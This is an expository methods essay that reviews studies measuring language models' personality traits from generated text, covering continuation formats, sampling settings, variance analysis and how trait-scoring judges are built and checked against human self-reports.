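Some tests look like sentence completion but produce no text to score. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire as fill-in-the-blank sentences. For example, "I often take the lead and act like a leader" became "I _ take the lead and act like a leader". They instructed the model to fill the blank with never, rarely, occasionally, often or always by replying with only the option number.

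This is still a questionnaire. The model picks one of five numbers, the scorer applies the keying, and a preference for one option can distort the result, as it did for Song and colleagues' base models. The model doesn't write a continuation in which a trait could appear without being asked about.

The format changed the models' scores. Each of four models took each version 100 times. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's conscientiousness fell from 4.59 with the original statements to 4.06 with the blanks, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.96 to 3.82. Sixty people who took all the versions gave very consistent answers, with correlations of .88 to .93 for the five traits. But those correlations measure whether the same people scored high or low each time, and would stay high even if everyone's score had shifted by half a point, so they don't show that people were unaffected by the format.

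### Half an essay

Half an essay gives the model far more context than a stem, and the other half provides a human continuation for comparison. *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) used over 2,000 of the essays Pennebaker and King collected from students, who wrote down their thoughts as they came. One student was waiting for a first evening with a fraternity, worried about fitting in and missed friends at home.

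Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (from 2024) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, continued the first half of each essay at a temperature of 0.7. The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning, and it often produced one continuation before the reasoning and another after it. The first prompt asked for 24 more sentences in the same style and tone. The second prompt added the writer's Big Five traits, each labeled only yes or no in the data.

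The researchers first compared the texts without a personality judge. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the models' continuations were less like the students' real second halves than the two halves of a student's essay were like each other. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 1.93 for Llama, 2.73 for the students and 3.87 for DeepSeek, so the title's phrase "predictable machines" fits only Llama. Adding the traits hardly changed these figures, but it raised Llama's word overlap with the real second halves from clearly below the human comparison (effect size −0.60) to slightly above it (0.15).

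The judge was a trained classifier from Hugging Face that gives each trait a score from 0 to 1:

| Text | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama, given traits | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek, before reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
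| DeepSeek, after reasoning | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, given traits, before reasoning | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek, given traits, after reasoning | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Dzhubaeva and colleagues emphasise openness, which was lower for the models in every condition, and suggest that the models lack the spontaneity of human writing. That may be right, but the scores for the other traits make the judge look unreliable. The models' texts have only two profiles, one very extraverted and disagreeable, the other introverted and very agreeable. DeepSeek's text switches from one to the other when the model is given the writer's traits and reasons about them.

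In the published samples, two different passages by DeepSeek have identical scores on all five traits, to three decimal places. This is either a copying error or a sign that the classifier barely responds to the text. A passage in which Llama mostly repeated that it was going to be quiet scored 0.56 for extraversion, above the students' average.

The design could also have made better use of the essays. According to the description of the statistics, the students' averages come from the first halves, so the tests compare each continuation with its own opening instead of with what the student wrote next. The averages also can't show whether the models followed the trait information, because a model that wrote outgoing text for the extraverts and shy text for the introverts might have the same average as one that ignored the labels. Comparing the continuations for those two groups would distinguish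 these cases. The same comparison without the labels in the prompt would show how much of the writer's personality the model picks up from the first half.

### Situations to respond to

A situation or question gives the model something to react to. Similarly, a tweet or Reddit question sets the subject and tone, and the model writes the reply. The researcher has to choose situations that suit the trait. According to trait activation theory, as Wang, Wang and colleagues summarise it, people show a trait mainly when the situation gives them occasion to. A crowded party can bring out extraversion, but an observer there would learn little about whether someone pays bills on time.

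Situations also tend to constrain behaviour. Almost any reply to a grieving friend will sound agreeable, whoever writes it. This may have affected Nagao and colleagues' dialogues. When they told the model to be open or neurotic, its score for that trait rose clearly above its score in ordinary chat. Scores rose less when they told it to be conscientious or agreeable, perhaps because polite conversation already requires both.

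Questions can also lead a model to name its traits instead of showing them. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), models answered a set of questions while simulating an assigned personality, and Claude sometimes stated its traits outright even though the prompt prohibited this. A judge may base its score on the trait word alone, so researchers should search for such statements and score those texts separately.

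### Almost no opening

The fairest test is arguably to let the model write freely. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) came close to this. They gave 16 models 36 short seeds with no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and collected 16,000 texts from each model.

Topics differed by model family. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable models. Llama models wrote literature most often (9.1%), DeepSeek models wrote more about religion than the others, and Qwen models produced many multiple-choice exam questions. The pattern was nearly the same in both halves of the seeds, so it seems to depend more on the models than on particular seeds.

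These preferences might count as part of a model's personality, if personality means a lasting disposition. But a judge trained on personal writing can't be relied on to score computer code, and a difference in extraversion between two models might only mean that one writes more fiction. The models also got stuck repeating a phrase in 6.8% of the texts, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut each of these texts where the repetition began.

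A chat model normally gets some instruction, so the nearest equivalent to an empty prompt is permission to write about anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models write 20 essays each on topics of their choice. The models chose very similar topics. Memory was the subject of 38 essays and attention of 28, and silence and stillness were also popular. The models seldom wrote anything informative, although most of their writing for users is informative. A judge would probably rate nearly all of these essays thoughtful and none outgoing, and those ratings would be little help in learning how the models differ or how they write an email.

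### What changes with a chat model

A base model given the words "Let's think step by step." continues the text. A chat model often replies by asking what the user would like to think through, as Kwon and Zou observed. The difference comes from training and from the chat template, the markers that software puts around each message to show who is speaking and where the assistant's turn begins. The chat model has learned to write a reply after those markers, so it replies to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it.

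There are three ways to get a continuation anyway:

- **Ask for one.** Dzhubaeva and colleagues did this. It works with any chat model, but the request becomes part of the opening, and "the same style and tone" is an instruction to imitate.
- **Put the opening at the start of the assistant's turn.** The model then has to finish a sentence that it has apparently begun itself. Not every provider allows this.
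- **Leave out the template.** This requires direct control over the model's input, which usually means a downloadable model. The result describes the model as a text predictor and may not carry over to the assistant that people use.

The template also makes texts more alike. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. If the models all write in the same assistant style, the judge has less to tell them apart by.

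A chat model may refuse to continue an opening or may answer with a disclaimer. Given "On my day off I usually", it may reply that it is an AI and has no days off. The judge will still score that reply, although it doesn't show how the model would describe a day off. Refusals can distort questionnaires too. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGLM3-6B whether descriptions of it were accurate, it sometimes refused, and its scores fell on all five traits, including neuroticism, as they would if each refusal added nothing to the total. Researchers should count refusals separately and report them for each opening, because a model that refuses only the upsetting openings will otherwise look calmer than it is.

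### Settings and records

A study of the assistant that people use should by default apply the normal chat template, with either the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) for every model or no system prompt at all. A study of what training on text alone produces should use a base model and no template. A comparison of the two should include the same openings with and without the template, because otherwise the change of format could explain the difference.

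Temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, so repeated samples are nearly identical and don't show how much the model's text can vary. Higher temperatures produce more variety and eventually nonsense. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, found that temperature affected the questionnaire scores of six models, especially for neuroticism and extraversion. It is uncertain whether temperature affects scores from continuations as much. A researcher can use one setting between 0.7 and 1 for all models and repeat part of the study at another.

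Dzhubaeva and colleagues acknowledge that asking for exactly 24 sentences may produce unnatural writing. It is better to let the model write more than necessary and then cut every continuation to the same number of complete sentences. The cut text should also fit the judge's input limit. Their classifier could take only 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, so they had to average its results over pieces of each text.

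With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add openings than to take more samples of each. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why, using simulated data in which language models rate requests written by learners of English. Repeated ratings with the same prompt and model agreed almost perfectly, at .91 to .94. But a single rating scored only .74 for how well it would generalize to other prompts and models, where 1 is perfect. Repeating the rating five times raised this to .78, while using four differently worded prompts once each raised it to .84. The prompts here are instructions to a judge and the numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to openings. Lowering the temperature would make repeated ratings agree even more, but it would not reduce the differences between prompts.

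To let someone else repeat the study, the records should include the exact model version and date, the full template and system prompt, every opening, the sampling settings, and all the raw continuations, including refusals. Companies update their models without notice, so the raw texts may be the only remaining record of the version tested.

### Checking the openings

The researcher can first run the judge on the openings alone. A neutral set should score about the same as text with no personality content, such as a train timetable. If the openings score higher or lower than that, the researcher can balance them in pairs, for example "The best thing about a full house is" and "The best thing about an empty house is". The judge should then score each continuation without its opening, so that the opening's words don't affect the score.

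Even balanced openings can account for much of the variation in scores. To measure this, have one model continue 20 openings ten times each, and score all 200 texts for one trait. Two numbers are needed: *B*, the variance of the 20 opening averages, and *W*, the average variance among the ten texts from the same opening. Averages of ten texts differ a little by chance, so the variance due to the openings is *B* − *W*/10. Its share of the total is

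(*B* − *W*/10) / (*B* − *W*/10 + *W*).

If *B* is 0.40 and *W* is 0.60, the openings account for 0.34 out of 0.94, or 36%. That isn't a fault in itself, since people also write differently about funerals than about holidays. But it means that a score from three or four openings is weak evidence about the model in general, and that scores from different sets of openings aren't comparable.

With several models, the researcher can also measure whether an opening's effect on the score differs between models. Kishore gives R code for this kind of analysis. Adapted to openings, the formula is `score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|opening) + (1|model:opening)`, and the residual is the variation between samples. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) uses a similar analysis, with separate terms for model, temperature and prompt, to compare questionnaire scores before and after alignment training.

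Suppose the variance is 0.05 between models, 0.30 between openings, 0.10 for particular combinations of the two, and 0.55 between samples. When all models continue the same openings, the reliability of the differences between them is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10/*n* + 0.55/(*nk*)),

where *n* is the number of openings and *k* the number of samples of each. Ten openings with 50 samples each give .82. A hundred openings with five samples each give .96, for the same 500 texts per model. If each model's score has to stand on its own, for comparison with results from other openings, the denominator also includes 0.30/*n*, and the two figures become .55 and .91.

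Estimates of the variance between prompts are rough when there are few prompts. In Kishore's example, which used four, the estimate was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

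## Choosing a judge and checking it on human writing

A judge turns the continuations into trait scores. Karra and colleagues used an entailment classifier that was not trained on personality scores. The other options are a classifier trained on writing by people with known scores, a dictionary-based word count, and a general language model instructed to rate the text. All of them produce scores for any text, so a plausible profile is not evidence that the judge works. Researchers therefore test a judge on human writing first, comparing its scores with the writers' self-reports.

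### How a trained classifier is made

The classifier is trained on texts whose writers also filled in a personality questionnaire. Researchers can train it to predict the questionnaire score itself, such as 3.4 for extraversion, which makes the task a regression. More often they use a median split, which labels writers above the median score "high" and the rest "low". Like an MBTI letter, this label can flip with a tiny difference in score near the median, and it can treat scores of 3.5 and 5.0 as the same.

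An encoder then turns each text into a fixed-length list of numbers, known as an embedding. Encoders are language models too, and they give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The last part is an output layer, which can be as simple as a logistic regression. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability that the author is high on the trait:

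*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of .50, and a sum of 1.5 gives .82. Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the labels of the training texts as well as possible. Researchers with enough data can also fine-tune the encoder.

The test texts should come from people who wrote none of the training texts. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a person instead of a trait, even if it was not trained on the test texts themselves.

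Shem-Tov and Rabinovich (2025), in *Exploring the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality*, built five classifiers of this kind, one per trait, to compare Reddit users who follow different kinds of music. Each classifier combined a ready-made encoder, E5-large-v2, with logistic regression. For labeled training text, they had GPT-3.5 write 272 to 453 short passages per trait in the voice of people high or low on it, rather than using questionnaire scores as is usual. They tested the classifiers on new passages written by Gemini, so that the classifiers could not succeed by recognizing GPT-3.5's style. They also tried adding Facebook updates to the training text, using posts from the MyPersonality collection whose writers had questionnaire scores.

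| Training text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 passages | 87.4% | 93.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-3.5 passages and Facebook updates | 52.6% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 73.1% |

The accuracies in the top row are very high, given that guessing would be right about half the time, but the task was easy. In one of the extraverted passages, the writer says they thrive in social settings, "the more people, the merrier". Most people, even outgoing ones, don't write like that. The classifier may also have been helped by differences in topic. A published example of high agreeableness is about protecting ecosystems, and a classifier could learn from such passages that environmentalists are agreeable.

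In the bottom row, adding text with real questionnaire labels reduced accuracy for openness to little more than guessing. This may be because the two kinds of label mean different things. The GPT-3.5 labels record whether a text displays a trait, while the Facebook labels record whether its author claims to have the trait, even if the text doesn't display it.

Shem-Tov and Rabinovich then applied the classifiers to more than 500,000 Reddit posts and comments. Human raters agreed with the classifiers' high or low labels for 86.2% of a sample of 250, so the labels roughly match readers' judgments. The Reddit users never filled in a questionnaire, so we don't know whether their own answers would match the labels.

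A ready-made judge may be too inaccurate to use. The same authors tested three freely available tools on student essays with questionnaire labels, and the tools were right between 49.5% and 56.7% of the time, depending on the trait. One of the three had those essays in its training data, yet its accuracy never exceeded 53.2%.

### The collections that most judges learn from

A few collections of human writing recur throughout this research:

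| Collection | Authors and texts | Genre | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | About 2,470 psychology students, one essay each, averaging about 670 words | Twenty minutes of whatever came to mind, 1997–2004 | Big Five questionnaire, published as high or low |
| MyPersonality (public remainder) | 250 Facebook users, 9,917 updates | Status updates | Big Five questionnaire |
| PANDORA | 1,568 Reddit users with Big Five results, about 3 million posts | Online discussion | Users' test results, reported in several formats |
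| Kaggle MBTI | 8,600 forum members, 50 posts each | Discussion on Personality Café, a forum about personality | Members' MBTI types |

The Essays collection has the cleanest design, but its labels are crude. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich point out that one self-rating covers several hundred words, which may give conflicting signs of a trait, and that most of the texts they inspected belonged near the middle rather than at either extreme. The writers were also all students, so a classifier trained on their essays learns what extraversion looks like in someone who has just started college.

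PANDORA is far larger, which makes it attractive for training. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 935,102 of its posts. The labels all run from 0 to 100, but they mix test scores, percentiles and verbal descriptions, and a score of 60 is not the same as the 60th percentile. The bigger problem is that the study treated every post as an independent sample and reports no split by author. The average author contributed almost 600 posts, so if 80% of posts go into training at random, nearly everyone in the test set is in the training set too. A classifier could then do well by recognising an author's hobbies and favourite phrases and reproducing that author's label.

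An even simpler flaw in the Kaggle collection is that its writers often name their own types. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on the original posts and on a copy with every type name and type letter replaced by a symbol for an unknown word, which affected only 1.6% of the words. As a control, they masked the same proportion of words at random.

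They report the results as AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen extravert's text higher than a randomly chosen introvert's. Guessing gives an AUC of .50, however common each type is.

| Division | Original posts | Type words masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion–extraversion | .739 | .596 | .729 |
| Intuition–sensing | .735 | .565 | .751 |
| Feeling–thinking | .816 | .744 | .814 |
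| Judging–perceiving | .743 | .600 | .731 |

When the type words were masked, the classifier lost most of its apparent skill on three of the four divisions. Masking random words made almost no difference, so the loss was not caused simply by having fewer words. Much of the loss would not have shown up in accuracy, which fell only from 88.8% to 86.2% for intuition and sensing. One side of that division is much more common in the collection, so a classifier can score well by nearly always choosing it.

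Even the masked results may be too favourable, because the posts still contained "ni", "ti" and "fe", which are abbreviations from type theory, and "7w6", a label from another personality system. The masking symbol became the strongest sign of an extravert. The distinction between feeling and thinking held up best, with words such as "love" for feeling and "logic" for thinking, but people who know their type may also describe themselves in its vocabulary. A judge trained on the unmasked posts relies mostly on words that an ordinary continuation doesn't contain.

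### Asking a language model to rate the text

A general language model can also rate texts zero-shot, with instructions but no labelled examples. A common failure is to give nearly every writer the same rating.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five models whether each trait was present or absent in texts from Essays, MyPersonality and PANDORA. The models were GPT-4 and four small ones with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's best systems. Only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and collection reached an F1 score of .50 for both answers, "present" and "absent". F1 combines how many of the true cases a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

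A coin flip would reach that threshold on balanced data. The threshold is harder to reach on PANDORA, where the authors counted only high scorers as having a trait. Only 18% of those texts are labeled "conscientious", so a coin flip would get an F1 of about .26 for that trait, while a judge that always answers "absent" would be 82% accurate. Longer prompts that described the traits did not solve the problem and mainly made the models answer "present" more often.

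GPT-4o shows the same tendency. *PsyTEx* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it correctly labelled 94% of the essays by students high in neuroticism, but only 12% of those by students low in it. Its overall accuracy was 53%, so the 94% figure alone would make it look like a much better judge than it was.

#### Which words drive the ratings

Bhandarkar and colleagues also asked each model to mark the passages relevant to a trait, removed those passages, and had the model rate the remaining text. Average accuracy hardly changed, and for GPT-4o it was 57% before and after. But GPT-4o's answers did change. With the relevant passages, it correctly identified 89% of students high in openness and 20% of those low in it. Without them, it identified about 46% and 75%. GPT-4o apparently relied on the passages to judge openness, but they had little to do with students' questionnaire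 scores.

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, removed words by a fixed rule. They masked most topical words and kept function words (such as "the", "I" and "because"), words for emotions and ways of thinking, and punctuation. If a rating survives this, the remaining words were enough to support it. Their largest test used GPT-5.4-mini on the whole Essays collection. The figures are correlations between the model's high or low labels and the students' own:

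| Text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full essay | .168 | .220 | .187 | .151 | .115 |
| Topical words masked | .158 | .121 | .147 | .150 | .083 |

The correlation for conscientiousness fell by almost half, so the model seems to have relied heavily on what the students were writing about. This fits Saeteros and colleagues' finding that "homework" and "assignment" were among the most influential words for conscientiousness in their trained classifiers. The correlation for agreeableness didn't depend on topic at all. One reason may be that people can swear about anything, and swearing was among the clearest signs of low agreeableness in Saeteros and colleagues' word comparison.

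The genre of the text mattered more than the choice of model. Harbison and Goel also tested five commercial models on introductions that 226 graduate students had posted to a course forum. Extraversion was the only trait the models detected regularly, in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt, and masking reduced this to two. Single Facebook updates, averaging 17 words, were nearly useless. Four of 50 correlations were statistically detectable, when chance alone would produce two or three.

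Asking the model to explain its judgements can't replace these tests. When Harbison and Goel told GPT-4o-mini to rely on language and style, the share of its explanations that mentioned topics or demographics fell from 50% to 32%. But with the basic prompt, it mentioned sport and fitness as often in incorrect judgements of high extraversion as in correct ones.

#### More text and several models

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by people who know the person typically do, and averaging across all the models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health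 outcomes, which is evidence that they reflect more than how people fill in questionnaires.

*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, reports that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. It also says that the study, which had just over 160 participants, did not test the models against friends or family, so the comparison is with figures from other research. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Derner and colleagues made a direct comparison in 2024 with 155 Czech participants and found that partners and outside raters consistently did better than GPT-4, an older model.

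A follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of when this works. It studied 108 people who had each recorded about 15 diary entries averaging 120 words, which gave the models some 1,800 words per person. The researchers averaged ratings of psychological problems, on a scale from 0 to 100, across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. These ratings correlated at .42 with self-reports. The study did not rate the Big Five, but its set-up is easy to copy. It provides much more text than a single essay, allows for degrees instead of forcing a high or low label, and reduces the effect of any one model's quirks.

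### Putting the results on one scale

An accuracy of 62%, an AUC of .65 and a correlation of .35 look like very different achievements, but they are about the same. If the judge's scores and the questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve, and the researcher splits both at the median, a correlation *r* between them implies

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A correlation of .30 therefore gives an accuracy of 60%. If only the questionnaire scores are split, the corresponding formula is

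AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(*r*/√2),

which gives .64 for the same correlation. The right-hand column of the table uses these formulas in reverse. The conversions are approximate, because real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly.

| Judge and text | Reported result | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Accuracy 50%, AUC .50 | 0 |
| All word categories together, pooled studies | 5% of variation | .22 |
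| GPT-5.4-mini, one essay (Harbison and Goel) | Correlation of high/low labels .12–.22 | .18–.34 |
| Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, Essays (Saeteros and colleagues) | Accuracy 59–64% | .28–.42 |
| Word counts and emotion dictionaries, PANDORA (Maharjan and colleagues) | AUC .63–.66 | .29–.35 |
| OpenAI embeddings, PANDORA (Maharjan and colleagues) | AUC .82–.83 | .68–.70 |
| Six models averaged, diaries (Ringwald and colleagues) | Correlation .42, psychological problems | .42 |

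Ringwald and colleagues cite correlations of .43 to .45 between people's self-reports and ratings by others who know them. A rater at that level would get about 65% of median-split labels right. The accuracies around 60% reported in the literature are not far below that, but they are still much too low for judging an individual from one text.

Older zero-shot results fall in the same range. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people's personalities from their Facebook updates, and the ratings had an average correlation of .29 with self-reports.

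The PANDORA result stands out, perhaps because embeddings capture a great deal that word counts miss. But a correlation near .70 from posts that average 90 words would be far better than acquaintances manage. Embeddings are also much better than word counts for recognising individual authors and their favourite topics, which may explain part of the result. I would not treat .82 as the accuracy to expect on new people until someone repeats the test on authors outside the training set.

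Interviews have produced high figures too. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words. In the better of two runs, its predictions for people outside the training set correlated with their self-reports at .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. GPT-5 mini, which was given instructions but not fine-tuned, did poorly on the same transcripts.

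The difference between the two approaches is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 518 participants came from five studies, including studies of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and each study had its own questions. If the groups also differed in their average conscientiousness, a model could improve its predictions by using mentions of fires to identify the firefighters. Correlations within each group would show whether this happened.

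Other evidence favours training a judge. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models agreed best with self-reports and zero-shot models worst, although every method showed some validity. A researcher with several hundred labelled texts that resemble the planned continuations should therefore train a judge on them. Without such texts, averaging numerical ratings from several strong language models is better than using a downloaded classifier of unknown quality.

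### Which traits are hardest to read

No single trait is the hardest to predict in every case. Di Cursi and colleagues had the most trouble with extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-5.4-mini was also weakest on neuroticism in the essays, but in the interviews most methods failed to predict openness. The fine-tuned classifiers of Saeteros and colleagues did worst on agreeableness, at 59%, and best on openness, at 64%. That gap is too small to mean much, because the test set was a tenth of the essays, about 250, and an accuracy measured on 250 authors is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

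The type of writing explains some of the disagreement. A student who writes down every passing thought in the first weeks of college will probably mention worry, homesickness or a deadline, whatever their usual temperament. This may be why GPT-4o labeled nearly all of these students neurotic. Extraversion shows too little in this kind of writing, because someone writing alone has few occasions to be sociable. It was easier to detect in the course introductions, which asked about hobbies and interests.

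Chawota and colleagues found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait produced more relevant material than generic prompts did, and that the scores agreed better with self-reports. The choice of opening therefore also limits which traits a judge can detect.

### What the judge has learned to predict

A classifier trained on questionnaire scores learns which texts come from people who describe themselves as extraverted, rather than extraversion itself. The most literal reading of a score of 3.8 for a text is that people who write like this tend to rate themselves at about 3.8. The judge therefore also learns people's mistakes about themselves.

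Zero-shot judges can also be asked to predict self-ratings. Ringwald and colleagues, for example, told their models to "respond as if you are the participant". This makes sense when a person wrote the text, because the judge's predictions can be checked against that person's own answers. If a language model wrote the continuation, the judge is estimating how a human author of it would fill in a questionnaire, and the model may answer quite differently.

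Random error in the questionnaire also limits how well any judge can appear to do. Error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, which can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the judge has a reliability of .70, the maximum correlation is √(.80 × .70) = .75, even if both measure the same trait.

Labels can instead come from people who read the texts. Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict readers' direct ratings of the writing, and the predictions correlated with those ratings at .83 on average. This task is easier because the raters knew only what was in the text. Readers' ratings are arguably the better labels for studying how a chatbot comes across to its users. Self-report labels are useful for comparing the results with the chatbot's own questionnaire answers, since both are then on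 the same kind of scale, but they add a lot of noise because text is more weakly related to self-report.

### Checks before use

A judge's published accuracy is rarely a good guide to its accuracy in a new study, because the texts, their lengths and their authors differ. Five checks on human writing are worth doing with the same judge and settings that will score the continuations.

The judge must be tested on authors whose writing it wasn't trained on. If there are several texts per author, this means assigning each author to either training or testing before cutting the texts into pieces. The number of authors matters more than the number of pieces. With 100 test authors, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about .11 to .47, which ranges from almost useless to as accurate as a friend's judgment. If the judge is a general language model, public essays and their labels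 may also have been in its training data. Harbison and Goel avoided this by using course introductions that had never been public.

A study should report results separately for each trait, and for high and low scorers within each trait. An average over five traits can hide one that the judge cannot detect, and overall accuracy can hide a judge that labels every writer neurotic. A study can still use a judge that fails on some traits to measure the traits on which it passes.

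A classifier is well calibrated if, among texts to which it gives a probability of .80, about 80% come from people who are high on the trait. Shem-Tov and Rabinovich's classifiers may well fail this check on ordinary writing, since they learned from extreme examples. Asking a language model how confident it is doesn't help much. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Piastra and Catellani found that GPT-4's stated confidence was unreliable and that asking for it made the ratings worse.

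A well-calibrated regression judge's scores vary much less than questionnaire scores. Their standard deviation is the questionnaire's standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose people average 3.3 for extraversion with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge's scores correlate .40 with self-report. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of only 0.32. About 23% of people would score above 3.9 on the questionnaire, but only about 3% of texts would get a score that high from the judge. A continuation that the judge scores at 3.9 is therefore much more unusual than a person who scores 3.9 on the questionnaire.

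The human test texts should also be as long as the model's continuations. If the continuations will be 100 words long, the researcher should cut the human texts to 100 words and measure the correlation again, because a result from 700-word essays is weak evidence of how well the judge works on shorter texts. If the study will average 50 continuations per model, the human test should also average several texts per author where possible. Averaging helps only when each text contains at least a little information about the trait.

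The last check tests whether the judge relies mainly on topic. A simple version compares it with a second classifier that receives only the nouns from each text, or just a topic label such as "sport" or "family". If the second classifier predicts the questionnaire scores almost as well, the judge may be relying mostly on subject matter. That might be acceptable for people, who choose their subjects partly because of who they are. In a study of continuations, the researcher chooses the subject by writing the opening, so such a judge would mostly score the researcher's choices.

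## Testing whether the judge works on text written by a model

A judge that passes every check on human writing has learned which wording goes with which trait in people. The transfer problem is that the same wording may not go with the same trait in a language model, which produces text by a different process.

Let *x* be a text and *y* its writer's trait score. The judge learns from human examples to estimate the average *y* for a given *x*. This estimate can be wrong for a language model in two ways. The model may write texts unlike almost all of those in the training data, a problem called covariate shift. It may also write familiar texts for which the average *y* differs between models and humans, a problem called concept shift.

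As an example of unfamiliar wording, suppose a judge learned from student essays that using long words correlates weakly with openness. It adds 0.5 to its sum for each standard deviation by which a text's use of long words exceeds the students' average. Nearly all students are within two standard deviations of that average, so long words add at most about 1 to their sums. If a chat model's continuation is five standard deviations above the average, long words add 2.5, which alone is enough for a .92 probability of high openness. No student wrote like that, so nobody knows whether the correlation holds that far from the average.

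The link between wording and personality may not hold when a model writes the text. People who often write "Thank you so much for your patience, I really appreciate it" may well be more agreeable than average, so a high agreeableness score would be reasonable for them. A chat model writes the same sentence because its developers trained it to be polite to everyone, so its high score may reflect only that training.

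Trained politeness should count as agreeableness, since people learn their manners too, but only if the model's text also shows trust in others and a willingness to give way in quarrels, as polite people tend to show.

Researchers can detect unfamiliar wording by comparing texts, but this won't reveal a broken link between text and *y*, because the texts may be identical even when the link is broken. For that they need separate evidence about *y*, and for a model they first have to decide what *y* is. It could be the impression the text makes on readers, a personality the researchers assigned to the model, or the model's behaviour in some other task.

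### From forum posts to tweets

Xiaoyang Song led the 2023 study in which reversing the answer options changed base models' questionnaire scores. *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (Song, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) scored generated text instead of questionnaire answers. Its judge was four copies of Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned to predict one letter of a person's MBTI type from 50 of their posts. On held-out members of the forum used for training, the judge got 93.3% of single letters and 81.0% of full types right. The best earlier system listed in the paper got 37.6% of full types right.

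Those accuracies apply to a forum about personality, where members often name their own types, but the researchers then used the judge on tweets. They asked ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama-2-chat for 4,500 posts about news events from November 2023 and 5,000 comments on other people's tweets about topics such as Bitcoin, food and fitness. For each model and each kind of tweet, they drew 100 random sets of 50 texts and had the judge assign a personality type to each set. The table shows the most frequent type.

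| Writer | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | INFJ | INFJ |
| Llama-2-7B | ESTJ | INFP |
| Llama-2-13B | ESTJ | INFP |
| Llama-2-70B | ESTJ | INFJ |
| Eight celebrities | INFJ (7), INTJ (1) | INFJ (6), INTJ (1), ENTJ (1) |

Going from ESTJ to INFP changes all four letters. Song and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, have different personalities in different roles. ChatGPT's type stayed the same, but they count it as inconsistent too, because its posts were classified as INFJ and INFP about equally often, while its comments were mostly INFJ. This is weak evidence of a change, since a writer near the line between judging and perceiving would alternate between those two types anyway.

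The judge gave seven of the eight celebrities the same type for their posts and their comments. This was meant to show that the models' inconsistency comes from the models and not from the judge. But the judge also typed seven of the eight as INFJ from their posts, and a judge that leans towards INFJ will look consistent whoever is writing.

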